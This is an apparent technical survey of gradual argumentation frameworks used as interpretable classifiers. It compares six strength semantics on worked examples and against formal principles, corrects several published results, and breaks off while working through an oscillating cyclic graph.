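# Gradual argumentation frameworks for interpretable machine learning: semantics, graph structure and limits

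## Reasons as a weighted graph: the basic definitions

A gradual argumentation framework is a mathematical model of a debate. Its nodes are arguments, its edges are attacks and supports between them, and a numerical rule gives every argument a strength between 0 (full rejection) and 1 (full acceptance). These frameworks come from formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies what to accept when reasons conflict. Researchers have used them to recommend products, aggregate reviews and detect fake news. *Foundations for Solving Classification Problems with Quantitative Abstract Argumentation* (Potyka, 2020) also proposes using them to build a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into classes, as a graph whose reasons a person can follow.

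### From attacks to graded strengths

Gradual argumentation builds on an abstraction from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which treated an argument as an entity whose role is "solely determined by its relations to other arguments". The argument's wording and the quality of its premises play no part. A framework in this original sense is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which.

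Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A blames B's government for blocking negotiations, because it does not recognise A's government. B replies that A's government does not recognise B's either. A answers that B's government is a terrorist one, which would justify withholding recognition. A's opening accusation and B's reply attack each other, and A's final remark attacks B's reply. Dung calls an argument acceptable, relative to a set of arguments, if the set attacks each of the argument's attackers. If no arguments are accepted at first, the final remark can be accepted because nothing attacks it. It attacks the reply, which is the only attacker of the opening accusation, so the accusation can then be accepted too. The reply is not accepted, because no argument defends it against the final remark. This result depends only on which arguments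 attack which, so it would be the same if the three arguments were about another subject.

This does not allow for degrees. In another of Dung's examples, one argument is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, the other is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and each attacks the other. A cautious reasoner accepts neither argument, while a bolder one may accept either. The framework cannot record that one reason is better than the other, and it can represent a reason for a claim only as an attack on the arguments against it.

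Later work filled both gaps. Bipolar frameworks, which *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) traces to Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex in 2005, add support edges. Potyka considers these edges vital for classification, because a decision about a label should rest on the reasons for it as well as those against it. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that, under the two most studied readings of support, every bipolar framework translates into an equivalent one with only attacks. On their own, then, support edges mainly make a debate easier to write down.

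The larger change is to give each argument a numerical base score, the strength it has before its attackers and supporters are counted. The score can come from many sources, and Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, mention search results and votes. An argument's final strength depends on its base score and on the strengths of its attackers and supporters. This strength looks like a probability but is calculated differently. Probabilistic argumentation, a separate line of work, assigns probabilities to possible versions of the whole graph and adds up the probabilities of the versions in which an argument survives. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, whereas strengths usually take little computation.

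The classifiers use a scale from 0 to 1, on which an argument with strength 0 has no influence. A completely rejected argument therefore has the same effect as one that was never made. Mossakowski and Neuhaus also allow scales such as −1 to 1, on which an argument that every voter rejects can differ in strength from one that splits the voters.

### The definition and the two-step update

Spieler, Potyka and Staab (2021), in *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms*, define a framework as a tuple (A, E, β, w):

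- A is a set of arguments.
- E is a set of directed edges between arguments.
- β gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1.
- w gives every edge a weight from −1 to 1. An edge with a negative weight is an attack and an edge with a positive weight is a support.

Details vary between papers. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) lets the weights be any real numbers. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) keeps attacks and supports in two separate lists and weights both kinds of edge from 0 to 1. The single list with signed weights is convenient for learning because training can turn an attack into a support by moving its weight through zero. It suits rules that add up contributions, but Potyka warns that it may not suit other rules.

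The same object, with or without edge weights, is called a gradual argumentation framework (GAF), a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), a weighted attack/support argumentation graph or, in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026), a quantitative bipolar argumentation graph. "Bipolar" means that there are supports as well as attacks, and "quantitative" means that arguments have numerical strengths. This report uses "argument graph" for all of them.

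A gradual semantics is a rule that computes the strengths of arguments from their base scores and the edges between them. Mossakowski and Neuhaus showed that all the rules then in the literature for graphs with both attacks and supports work in two steps. An aggregation function first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number. An influence function then moves the argument's base score up or down according to that number. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) reports no known gradual semantics outside this scheme. The rules differ in which two functions they use, and they can assign very different strengths to the arguments in the same debate.

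A crude rule is enough to show the mechanics. Aggregation multiplies the strength of each attacker or supporter by the weight of its edge and adds up the products. Influence adds this sum to the base score and cuts the result off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside the scale. The rule can be applied to three arguments about a bank customer. *Loan* is the claim that the bank should grant a loan. *Income* is the claim that the customer has a steady income, and it supports *loan* with weight 0.4. *Payslips* is the observation that two recent payslips are missing, and it attacks *income* with weight −0.5.

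| Argument | Base score | Aggregate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips | 0.6 | 0 (no incoming edges) | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.8 | −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Loan | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 |

The order of the rows matters. *Payslips* has no incoming edges, so it keeps its base score. Its strength settles that of *income*, which in turn settles that of *loan*. One pass through the graph, always taking an argument after its attackers and supporters, is enough. Such an order exists whenever the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of edges leads from an argument back to itself, and the work then grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. (In a graph with cycles one has to update the strengths repeatedly, and they may never settle.)

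Without *payslips*, *income* would stay at 0.8 and *loan* would reach 0.82. The missing payslips therefore lower *loan* by 0.12, although no edge joins the two. People hope to read effects like this off larger graphs.

### The logistic function and log-odds

The crude rule has an obvious defect at the ends of the scale. A claim with base score 0.5 reaches 1 once its aggregate is 0.5, and after that a hundred further supporters change nothing. Several rules avoid the hard cut-off with a smooth curve instead. The most important curve for what follows is the logistic function,

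φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which takes any number and returns one strictly between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2, and it flattens out towards 1 and 0 without touching them.

To use the logistic function φ, one has to put the base score on the same unbounded scale as the aggregate, which is done by taking its log-odds. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. A score of 0.5 has log-odds 0, and a score of 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.39. The logistic function is the inverse of this conversion, so φ(1.39) is 0.8, up to rounding.

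In *Interpreting Neural Networks*, Potyka builds an influence function from the two. Take the log-odds of the base score, add the aggregate, and apply the logistic function:

strength = φ( ln(β / (1 − β)) + aggregate ).

This rule multiplies the base odds by e^aggregate. For *income*, the base odds of 4 are multiplied by e^(−0.3), about 0.74, which gives odds of 2.96 and a strength of 0.75. *Loan* then has an aggregate of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 and a strength of 0.57, compared with 0.70 under the crude rule for the same graph and weights. The rule is called the MLP-based semantics because it uses the same arithmetic as a multilayer perceptron, a common type of neural network.

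Converting base scores to log-odds before applying the logistic function φ ensures that an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system that skips this step and applies φ directly to the base scores. An isolated argument then ends up between φ(0) = 0.50 and φ(1) ≈ 0.73, whatever its base score, so one that everyone had rejected at the outset would come out undecided.

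In this formula, no finite aggregate can change a base score of exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite. If edge weights stay between −1 and 1, a single edge can shift the log-odds by at most 1, which is enough to raise a score from 0.5 to 0.73. A strong verdict then needs either several edges or a base score already on that side of 0.5.

### From a table of data to a layered graph

In a classification problem, each case is a list of feature values, and the task is to assign it one label from a fixed set. For example, a bank might use each customer's age and income to label them "credit-worthy" or "not credit-worthy". The training data are past cases with their correct labels.

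Numerical and categorical data must be converted into arguments before they can be used in an argument graph. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Meta-heuristics* (Potyka, Bazo and colleagues, 2022) uses one argument for a yes-or-no feature and one argument per category for a feature with several categories. A continuous feature such as age is first divided into bins, for example "teenager" and "middle-aged", with one argument per bin. The bin boundaries can come from quantiles, which put equal numbers of cases in each bin, or from values that occur in the data. For a given case, the argument that matches the feature's value gets base score 1 and the feature's other arguments get 0. An argument with strength 0 has no influence, so only the matching arguments affect the rest of the graph.

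Binning makes the inputs easier to read but less precise. With a boundary at 60, the classifier receives different age inputs for customers aged 59 and 61, but may receive the same input for customers aged 25 and 59. Spieler and colleagues acknowledge that binning introduces a bias, and suggest as future work "fuzzy" arguments whose acceptance would decrease gradually towards the edge of an interval.

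The graph is arranged in layers. The first layer contains the input arguments and the last contains the class arguments, one per label, though a single class argument can be enough when there are only two labels. Between them there may be one or more layers of meta-arguments, each representing a combination of simpler arguments. Edges run only towards later layers, so the graph is acyclic and one forward pass classifies a case. If there are several class arguments, softmax then rescales their strengths to sum to 1, and the classifier chooses the label with the largest share.

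Potyka illustrates this with a toy version of a census problem, in which age, education and class of work are used to predict whether someone earns an above-average salary. Age has three bins and the other two features have three categories each, which gives nine input arguments. For any one person, exactly three of these have base score 1. Potyka reads one meta-argument in a hypothetical graph to mean roughly that an above-average salary is unlikely for a person aged 20 to 60 in the first education category, unless that person is in the third work class.

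The middle layer makes the "unless" possible. If the input arguments pointed straight at the class argument, the third work class would add the same amount to its aggregate for everybody, whatever their age or schooling. Spieler and colleagues note that, under the logistic rule, a graph without a middle layer is logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through the logistic function. A layer of meta-arguments is therefore worth adding only if it captures something logistic regression cannot. It also makes the graph harder to read, and Potyka expects interpretability to suffer as more layers are added.

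### What "interpretable" promises

The case for building such classifiers comes from a wider dispute in machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that models for decisions with serious consequences should be designed to be interpretable from the start, rather than explained afterwards. Rudin's 2021 slides on the same argument define a black box as a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. They give the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending. A typing error in such a score can mean years of extra prison time, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can follow the calculation.

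A post-hoc explanation describes an already trained model in a simpler form, such as a ranking of the features that mattered most. This description may not match what the model does. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but ordinary training optimises only for prediction, so nothing guarantees that the quantities in the explanation drive the output. Potyka and colleagues raise the same doubt about a more careful approach, which trains a neural network so that a decision tree (a branching series of questions) can approximate it well. The tree is still an approximation, and its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes, remains an open question.

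When the argument graph is itself the classifier, this doubt goes away, because the edges shown are the ones used in the calculation. The survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between work that merges an argumentation model with a learning model and work in which one only approximates the other. Both kinds produce diagrams of attacks and supports, and a reader cannot tell from the diagram alone which kind it is.

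Faithfulness alone does not make a model easy to understand, since even a network with millions of units is perfectly faithful to itself. An argument graph must also be small enough to read. Potyka and colleagues concede that a graph with millions of arguments would be no easier to read than the network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A person can do this for the loan example with pencil and paper. Decomposability is a separate and weaker property, which requires only that one can analyse the individual parts, such as a single weight, independently. A large argument graph might be decomposable but not simulatable.

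Even a small and faithful graph does not show that its reasons are causes or that they help users. If "teenager" attacks "credit-worthy", the edge describes how the classifier treats teenagers and is no evidence that youth causes people to default. *GFGE* (2026) defines the interpretability of models and of explanations separately, treats both as capacities, and notes that causal validity and benefit to users need their own evaluation. There is little evidence so far on benefit to users, and Rago and colleagues list the lack of user studies among the main gaps in research that combines argumentation with machine learning.

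## One debate evaluated by six strength formulas

Alfano and colleagues (2026) use a small debate about artificial intelligence and jobs. The main claim is that AI's effect on employment remains uncertain, because automation may replace some tasks but may also enable roles that nobody can predict yet. The one attacking argument is that automation will inevitably cause massive job losses, particularly in manufacturing and administration. The two supporting arguments are that earlier technological shifts sometimes led to new forms of work, and that some long-term studies suggest technology can complement human labour, though the effects may be modest and slow to appear.

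The claim has a base score of 0.5, the attacker 0.9, and the supporters 0.1 and 0.2. The edges are unweighted, so each attack counts as −1 and each support as +1. Nothing attacks or supports the attacker and supporters themselves, so they keep their base scores. Only the claim's strength has to be computed, and any difference between two semantics comes from applying their aggregation and influence functions once.

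### Four established formulas

DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", is the oldest of the four. Its predecessor, QuAD, scored the options in a decision by combining the arguments for and against each one, but its scores could jump. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) proposed DF-QuAD to remove the jumps.

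DF-QuAD combines the attackers into one number and the supporters into another. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, give the rule for two strengths v₁ and v₂ as v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, with any further strengths added in the same way. This is also how one calculates the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. The two supporters combine to 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28, and the single attacker stays at 0.9. The aggregate d is the difference, 0.28 − 0.9 = −0.62. The influence function then moves the base score β in direct proportion:

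strength = β(1 + d) if d ≤ 0, and β + (1 − β)d if d > 0.

For the claim this gives 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19.

The other three semantics add the supporters' strengths and subtract the attackers' strengths, which gives S = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.6. They differ only in how they use S.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim designed the Euler-based semantics to overcome a weakness in the way DF-QuAD combines strengths. Its influence function is

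strength = 1 − (1 − β²) / (1 + βe^S).

With β = 0.5 and e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.549, the fraction is 0.75 / 1.274, or about 0.59, and the claim's strength is 0.41.

The quadratic energy semantics, which Potyka proposed in 2018, first converts S into a number between 0 and 1, E = S² / (1 + S²), and then moves the base score that fraction of the way towards 0 or 1:

strength = (1 − E)β if S ≤ 0, and β + E(1 − β) if S > 0.

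Here E = 0.36 / 1.36 ≈ 0.26, and the strength is 0.37.

The MLP-based semantics, used earlier in the loan example, adds S to the log-odds of the base score and applies the logistic function φ to the sum. A base score of 0.5 has log-odds 0, so the final strength is φ(−0.6) = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.35.

| Semantics | Aggregate | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | −0.62 | 0.19 |
| Euler-based | −0.60 | 0.41 |
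| Quadratic energy | −0.60 | 0.37 |
| MLP-based | −0.60 | 0.35 |

The aggregates are almost identical, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the influence functions. DF-QuAD's aggregate can never go below −1, and its influence function reduces any argument's strength to 0 at that value. A sum has no lower limit, so an influence function for sums has to handle values such as −5 or −50 as well, and it therefore reduces strength less at −0.6.

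Alfano and colleagues print the same values for three of the semantics but give 0.62 for the MLP-based one. Their own formula gives 0.35. A value of 0.62 would also mean that a strong attacker and two weak supporters together raised the claim above its base score. The error matters to their argument because they introduce the debate as evidence that existing semantics can give very different and sometimes opposite results. With the corrected value, all four semantics put the claim below 0.5, though by different amounts.

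### The principles

A well-defined formula can still behave oddly, so researchers have defined formal conditions, called principles, that a reasonable semantics should meet. Potyka lists fourteen in *Interpreting Neural Networks*, twelve of them from Amgoud and Ben-Naim. The fourteen fall into four groups.

Six principles concern locality, meaning which parts of a graph may affect an argument at all:

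- Anonymity: strengths do not depend on what the arguments are called.
- Independence: parts of a graph with no edges between them do not affect each other.
- Directionality: an argument's strength depends only on arguments from which a path of edges leads to it.
- Equivalence: two arguments with the same base score and equally strong attackers and supporters have the same strength.
- Stability: an argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base score.
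- Neutrality: an argument with strength 0 has no effect on others.

Equivalence matters most for interpretability. It lets a reader explain an argument's strength from its direct attackers and supporters alone, and Mossakowski and Neuhaus note that this greatly reduces the mental effort. They also describe a rule without this property, which adds up the base scores of all of an argument's direct and indirect predecessors, giving less weight to those further away. In their example, two arguments with the same base score and equally strong direct predecessors get strengths of 2.5 and 3 (this rule is not limited to the scale from 0 to 1).

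Under monotony, adding an attacker or removing a supporter never raises an argument's strength. Under reinforcement, the same holds for making an attacker stronger or a supporter weaker. Both properties have a strict form, in which the argument's strength must fall. Potyka states the strict forms only for arguments whose base score is strictly between 0 and 1.

Four principles concern the balance between attack and support. Weakening requires an argument's strength to fall below its base score if its attackers outweigh its supporters, and strengthening requires it to rise above the base score if its supporters outweigh its attackers. Duality requires attacks and supports to have effects of equal size, so if an attack lowers an argument from 0.5 to 0.3, an equally strong support must raise it from 0.5 to 0.7. Under the Franklin principle, adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength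 leaves an argument's strength unchanged.

The remaining two concern the ends of the scale. Under resilience, an argument can reach exactly 0 or 1 only if its base score was already that value. Open-mindedness requires that enough attackers can push any argument arbitrarily close to 0, and enough supporters can push it arbitrarily close to 1. The two are compatible because an argument can approach 0 or 1 without reaching it.

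Mossakowski and Neuhaus divide these principles into structural, essential and optional ones. Structural principles define the kind of semantics under study. Anonymity in its basic form is structural because it rules out semantics that depend on an argument's premises, and they think such semantics could be interesting. They class Franklin and resilience as optional. They regard Franklin as a philosophical choice on which reasonable people may differ, and they doubt that one semantics will ever suit everybody.

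### Where the four formulas fail

In DF-QuAD, a claim with base score 0.5, one attacker of strength 1 and one supporter of strength 1 stays at 0.5, because the aggregate is 1 − 1 = 0. Adding a hundred more attackers of strength 1 still leaves it at 0.5, because the combined attack was already at its maximum of 1. Rago and colleagues proved that a single full-strength argument saturates the aggregate on its side. Under weakening and strict monotony, the extra attackers should lower the claim's strength.

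If no base score in the graph is exactly 1, DF-QuAD does not saturate completely, but even weak supporters limit how far attackers can lower a claim. In the jobs debate, the two supporters have a combined strength of 0.28. However many attackers join, their combined strength cannot exceed 1, so the aggregate cannot fall below 0.28 − 1 = −0.72, and the claim cannot fall below 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. This is why DF-QuAD fails open-mindedness in the 2020 comparison. It passed under an earlier definition in Potyka (2018), *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, which required only that the influence function approach 0 and 1 at the ends of its range. DF-QuAD's influence function does so, but the aggregate of an argument that already has supporters may never reach the lower end.

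The Euler-based semantics has a different floor, β², which the formula approaches as S falls without limit and e^S goes to 0. Potyka gives the example of an argument with base score 0.9 whose attackers are also each at 0.9. One attacker lowers it to 0.86, and ten or a hundred lower it to 0.81. Choosing a base score of 0.9 therefore in effect rules out rejecting the argument, however many attackers it has. Under quadratic energy, the same argument drops to about 0.50 with one attacker and about 0.01 with ten.

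The Euler-based semantics also violates duality. An attack of strength 0.8 lowers an argument with base score 0.5 by 0.11, to 0.39, while a support of the same strength raises it by about 0.15, to 0.65. Nothing about debates justifies this difference, and Potyka calls the treatment of attacks and supports "rather random".

The MLP-based semantics has neither problem, but it leaves base scores of exactly 0 and 1 fixed, a property Mossakowski and Neuhaus call stickiness. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a claim with base score 1 and one attacker of strength 1 stays at 1. The Euler-based semantics gives the same result because its floor, β², is also 1 in this case.

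Potyka considers this exception odd but minor, since there is usually little practical difference between a base score of 0.99 and one of 1. Under attack, however, the difference can be large. An argument with a base score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and ten attackers of strength 1 divide these odds by e^10, about 22,000, which leaves a strength below 0.01. At a base score of 1, the same ten attackers have no effect. Anyone who enters base scores by hand should therefore avoid 0 and 1 unless an argument is meant to be beyond dispute. For learned classifiers, Spieler and colleagues point out that the exception cannot cause trouble, because only the inputs have base scores of exactly 0 or 1, and no edges lead into them.

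Quadratic energy passes all of these tests and meets all fourteen principles. Potyka designed it to correct the asymmetry of the Euler-based semantics and its floor on strength.

### An objection to adding up

Alfano and colleagues nevertheless object to quadratic energy, and to every other semantics that aggregates by a sum. In their example, a claim has base score 1 and two attackers, each of strength 1. The sum is −2, E is 4/5, and the claim's strength falls to 0.2. Adding equal numbers of attackers and supporters, all of strength 1, leaves the sum at −2. A claim with 501 attackers and 499 supporters therefore gets the same strength, 0.2, as one with two attackers and no supporters. They think the strength should reflect that the larger debate is close to evenly split.

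Their remedy is to scale the sum down when there is much on both sides. Write P for the sum of the supporters' strengths and A for the sum of the attackers', so that S = P − A. The new aggregate is

δ = S × |S| / (P + A),

or, in a second variant, the same expression with the larger of P and A as the denominator. (If both are 0, δ is 0.) The factor |S| / (P + A) is the share of all the argument strength that is surplus to one side. With arguments on one side only, the share is 1 and δ equals the ordinary sum. In an almost even debate the share is close to 0, and so is δ.

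In the jobs debate, P is 0.3 and A is 0.9, so the ordinary sum is −0.6. The first variant gives δ = −0.36 / 1.2 = −0.3, and the second gives δ = −0.36 / 0.9 = −0.4.

Alfano and colleagues build two semantics on this aggregate. The first, mqe (modified quadratic energy), is quadratic energy with δ in place of S. For the claim about jobs, E is then 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.08 and the strength is 0.46. With the second variant of δ, the strength is 0.43.

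The other semantics, drl, takes its name from "double rectified linear unit", a function that cuts off any number above 1 or below −1. It stretches the base score to a scale from −1 to 1, adds γδ, applies the cut-off and converts the result back to a scale from 0 to 1. The constant γ determines how much the attackers and supporters count relative to the base score. Written out, the strength is simply

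β + γδ / 2, cut off at 0 and 1.

This is the crude rule from the loan example, except for the halving and the new aggregate. With γ = 1, the claim about jobs gets 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, or 0.30 with the second variant.

Both semantics give the intended answer in the large debate. With 501 attackers and 499 supporters of strength 1, δ is −4 / 1000 = −0.004 in the first variant. The claim starts at 1 and ends at 0.998 under drl and even closer to 1 under mqe.

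The jobs debate shows a drawback of mqe. It lowers the claim by only 0.04 or 0.07, although the attacker is at 0.9 and the supporters total only 0.3. This happens because mqe squares twice, once in computing δ and again in computing E, and squaring makes small numbers much smaller. Alfano and colleagues mention a version that uses |δ| in place of δ² but leave it to future work. That version would put the claim at about 0.38 in the first variant.

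They also compared the semantics on 600 generated graphs in which the goal argument had between 1 and 1,000 supporters and always two more attackers than supporters. The individual base scores were random, but chosen so that the sum stayed near −2. As the graphs grew, the average distance between the goal's base score and its final strength barely changed under the Euler-based, quadratic energy and MLP-based semantics, but shrank under mqe, drl and DF-QuAD. The first result was guaranteed in advance, since a formula that depends only on the base score and the sum must give a constant distance when both are held fixed. The experiment illustrates how the formulas differ but gives no evidence about which behaviour is right, because no one asked people how they would judge such debates.

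### The principle that the objection rejects

The argument against sums is also an argument against the Franklin principle, which says that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. Suppose a claim with base score 1 has two attackers, and we add a third attacker and a supporter, all of strength 1. Quadratic energy gives the claim a strength of 0.2 before and after the addition, as Franklin requires. The first variant of mqe gives 0.2 before and 0.5 after. Alfano and colleagues correctly report that mqe and drl satisfy all twelve principles in their comparison, but Franklin is not among the twelve.

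Dropping Franklin is a legitimate choice. Mossakowski and Neuhaus discuss semantics that count only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, and these do not satisfy it either. Which semantics to prefer depends on the arguments. If they are like independent and equally reliable witnesses, probability theory favours the sum. 501 witnesses against 499 are then exactly as informative as two against none, because each opposed pair cancels. If many of the arguments overlap or repeat one another, the exact surplus means little, and it is better to treat a near-even split as an open question. The graph does not show which case applies, so the designer has to decide.

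Alfano and colleagues are not consistent on this point, however. In one of their complaints about DF-QuAD, they take a claim with base score 1 and a single attacker of strength 1, which DF-QuAD scores at 0. Adding a second attacker and a supporter, both of strength 1, returns the score to 1. They call this counterintuitive because an attack and a support "of the same magnitude" have completely changed the result, an objection that appeals to the Franklin principle. On the same two graphs, their own mqe rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and drl from 0.5 to 0.83 (both in the first variant), which are smaller changes of the same kind.

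One of their formal results also needs correcting. Their Proposition 1 states that the new aggregate preserves the order of the sums: if S is at least as large for argument a as for argument b, then δ is at least as large for a as well. Two graphs with different totals are enough to refute this:

| Arguments, all of strength 1 | S | δ, first variant | δ, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attackers, no supporters | −2 | −2 | −2 |
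| 13 attackers, 10 supporters | −3 | −0.39 | −0.69 |

The argument with two attackers has the larger sum but the smaller δ. The paper's own worked example also conflicts with the proposition, since it lists several values of δ for the same sum of −2. If the order were preserved, equal sums would give equal values.

δ rises whenever the supporters' total P rises and the attackers stay fixed, and it falls whenever the attackers' total A rises and the supporters stay fixed. This weaker statement is enough for monotony, so adding a supporter never lowers an argument's strength under mqe or drl. But the surpluses alone are not enough to compare two arguments.

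### The six semantics compared

The table below combines Potyka's comparison of the four older semantics with the results of Alfano and colleagues for mqe and drl, with corrections where a hand calculation contradicts either source. "Interior" means that the principle holds if no base score in the graph is exactly 0 or 1. The drl entries assume γ = 1.

| Principle | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy | MLP-based | mqe | drl |
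|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six locality principles | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotony and reinforcement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Their strict forms | interior | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weakening and strengthening | interior | interior | yes | interior | yes | yes |
| Duality | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Franklin | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
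| Resilience | interior | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Open-mindedness | no | no | yes | interior | yes | yes |

DF-QuAD does not always cancel out an attacker and a supporter of equal strength, although Potyka's table lists it as satisfying the Franklin principle, which requires this. For example, a claim with base score 0.5 and one attacker at 0.9 has strength 0.05. Adding an attacker and a supporter at 0.5 each brings the combined attack to 0.95 and the combined support to 0.5, which raises the claim's strength to about 0.28. Under the Euler-based and MLP-based semantics, a claim stuck at 1 does not weaken when attacked and one stuck at 0 does not strengthen when supported, although both published tables list these semantics as fully satisfying weakening and strengthening.

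The two failures of drl come from its cut-off. If a claim with base score 0.5 has two attackers at 0.9, δ is −1.8, and 0.5 − 0.9 is below 0, so drl returns exactly 0, which breaches resilience. A third attacker at 0.9 leaves the claim at 0, which breaches strict monotony. Alfano and colleagues omit the resilience and Franklin principles from their table. They define monotony in its non-strict form and mark DF-QuAD as failing it, but Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, state that DF-QuAD satisfies the non-strict form and fails only the strict one. The DF-QuAD formula is consistent with their account. Since drl also fails the strict form, neither form separates the two semantics as the table does.

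The number of "yes" entries in a column is not an overall score, because the principles miss some differences between the semantics. The six semantics behave differently on graphs with cycles, and no principle in the table covers that. The principles also barely constrain the size of an effect. Quadratic energy satisfies all fourteen, and so would a version that responded half as strongly to every sum.

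### Strength as the weight of a reason

Readers of an argument graph tend to take its numbers as measures of how much each reason counts. One way to check this is to remove the attacker from the jobs debate and see how much the claim's strength rises.

| Semantics | With the attacker | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Euler-based | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
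| Quadratic energy | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MLP-based | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| mqe, first variant | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| drl, first variant | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The prediction of massive job losses, with the same strength of 0.9, lowers the claim's strength by 0.08 to 0.45, depending on the formula. A strength is therefore hard to interpret unless its semantics is reported with it.

Whether the six semantics agree on the verdict depends on the acceptance threshold. All six give the claim a strength below 0.5, so a system that accepts arguments above 0.5 would reject it under any of them. With a threshold of 0.4, only the Euler-based semantics and mqe would accept it.

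The choice of semantics can also change how arguments rank. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (Libman, Oren and Yun, 2024) evaluates one graph of four arguments with three semantics for graphs that contain only attacks. All three divide an argument's initial weight by a number that grows with the attack on it. The first measures the attack by the strongest attacker, the second by the sum of the attackers' strengths, and the third mainly by the number of attackers. The argument with the highest initial weight, 0.92, ranks first under the strongest-attacker rule with a strength of 0.58, second under the sum rule with 0.38, and last under the counting rule with 0.17.

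One response is to choose a formula that satisfies the principles an application needs. Cavatorta and Rago did this for graphs that represent how Israeli and Palestinian citizens reason about possible peace agreements. An agreement starts at 0.5 and counts as common ground if its final strength is higher. They wanted a guarantee that any agreement with stronger support than opposition would qualify. Under DF-QuAD, an agreement with a full-strength attacker and a full-strength supporter stays at exactly 0.5 whatever further support it gains, so it could fail to qualify. They rejected DF-QuAD for violating strict monotony and used quadratic energy. This settles which agreements end above 0.5, but how far above still depends on the particular curve that quadratic energy uses.

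The choice between sums and the alternatives also determines whether an edge's contribution is independent of the other arguments. Under the MLP-based semantics, an attacker of strength 0.9 always divides the odds of its target by e^0.9, about 2.5 (unless the target's base score is exactly 0 or 1), so a reader can apply that factor anywhere in the graph. The Euler-based and quadratic energy semantics also subtract a fixed 0.9 from the sum, but the resulting change in strength can't be expressed as simply. Under DF-QuAD, mqe and drl, even the contribution to the aggregate depends on the other attackers and supporters, so one can't say how much a reason counts without specifying the rest of the debate.

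## A graph whose strengths never settle: cycles, convergence and the cost of evaluation

In a graph without cycles, one can evaluate each argument after its attackers and supporters. A cycle makes this order impossible. In Dung's example about Nixon, the Quaker argument and the Republican argument attack each other, so neither strength can be computed before the other. The usual remedy is to start every argument at its base score and repeatedly update all the strengths together. Suppose both arguments have base score 0.5 and both attacks have weight −1. Under the MLP-based semantics, both strengths start at 0.5, then become 0.378, 0.407, 0.400 and 0.401, and barely change after that.

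The argument's strength is the limit of this process, a fixed point that a further update leaves unchanged. On some graphs the process has no limit, and the strengths are then undefined. *Strength Change Explanations* reserves a symbol for that outcome.

### Six arguments that oscillate

In *Interpreting Neural Networks*, Potyka gives an example with six arguments, from a family of graphs that Mossakowski and Neuhaus constructed two years earlier. Three arguments are blue, with base score 0.5, and three are green, with base score 0.4. Each argument attacks every argument of its own colour, including itself, with weight −0.7 and supports every argument of the other colour with weight 0.7.

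Arguments of the same colour have the same base score and the same incoming edges, so their strengths stay equal throughout. Two numbers therefore describe the whole graph, b for blue and g for green. Each blue argument receives three attacks of strength b and three supports of strength g, which gives an aggregate of 3 × 0.7 × (g − b). The log-odds of the base scores are 0 for blue and −0.405 for green, so one update is

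b′ = φ(−2.1(b − g)) and g′ = φ(−0.405 + 2.1(b − g)).

Only the difference d = b − g appears on the right-hand side. Subtracting the two equations gives a rule for d alone:

d′ = φ(−2.1d) − φ(−0.405 + 2.1d).

| Update | Blue | Green | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
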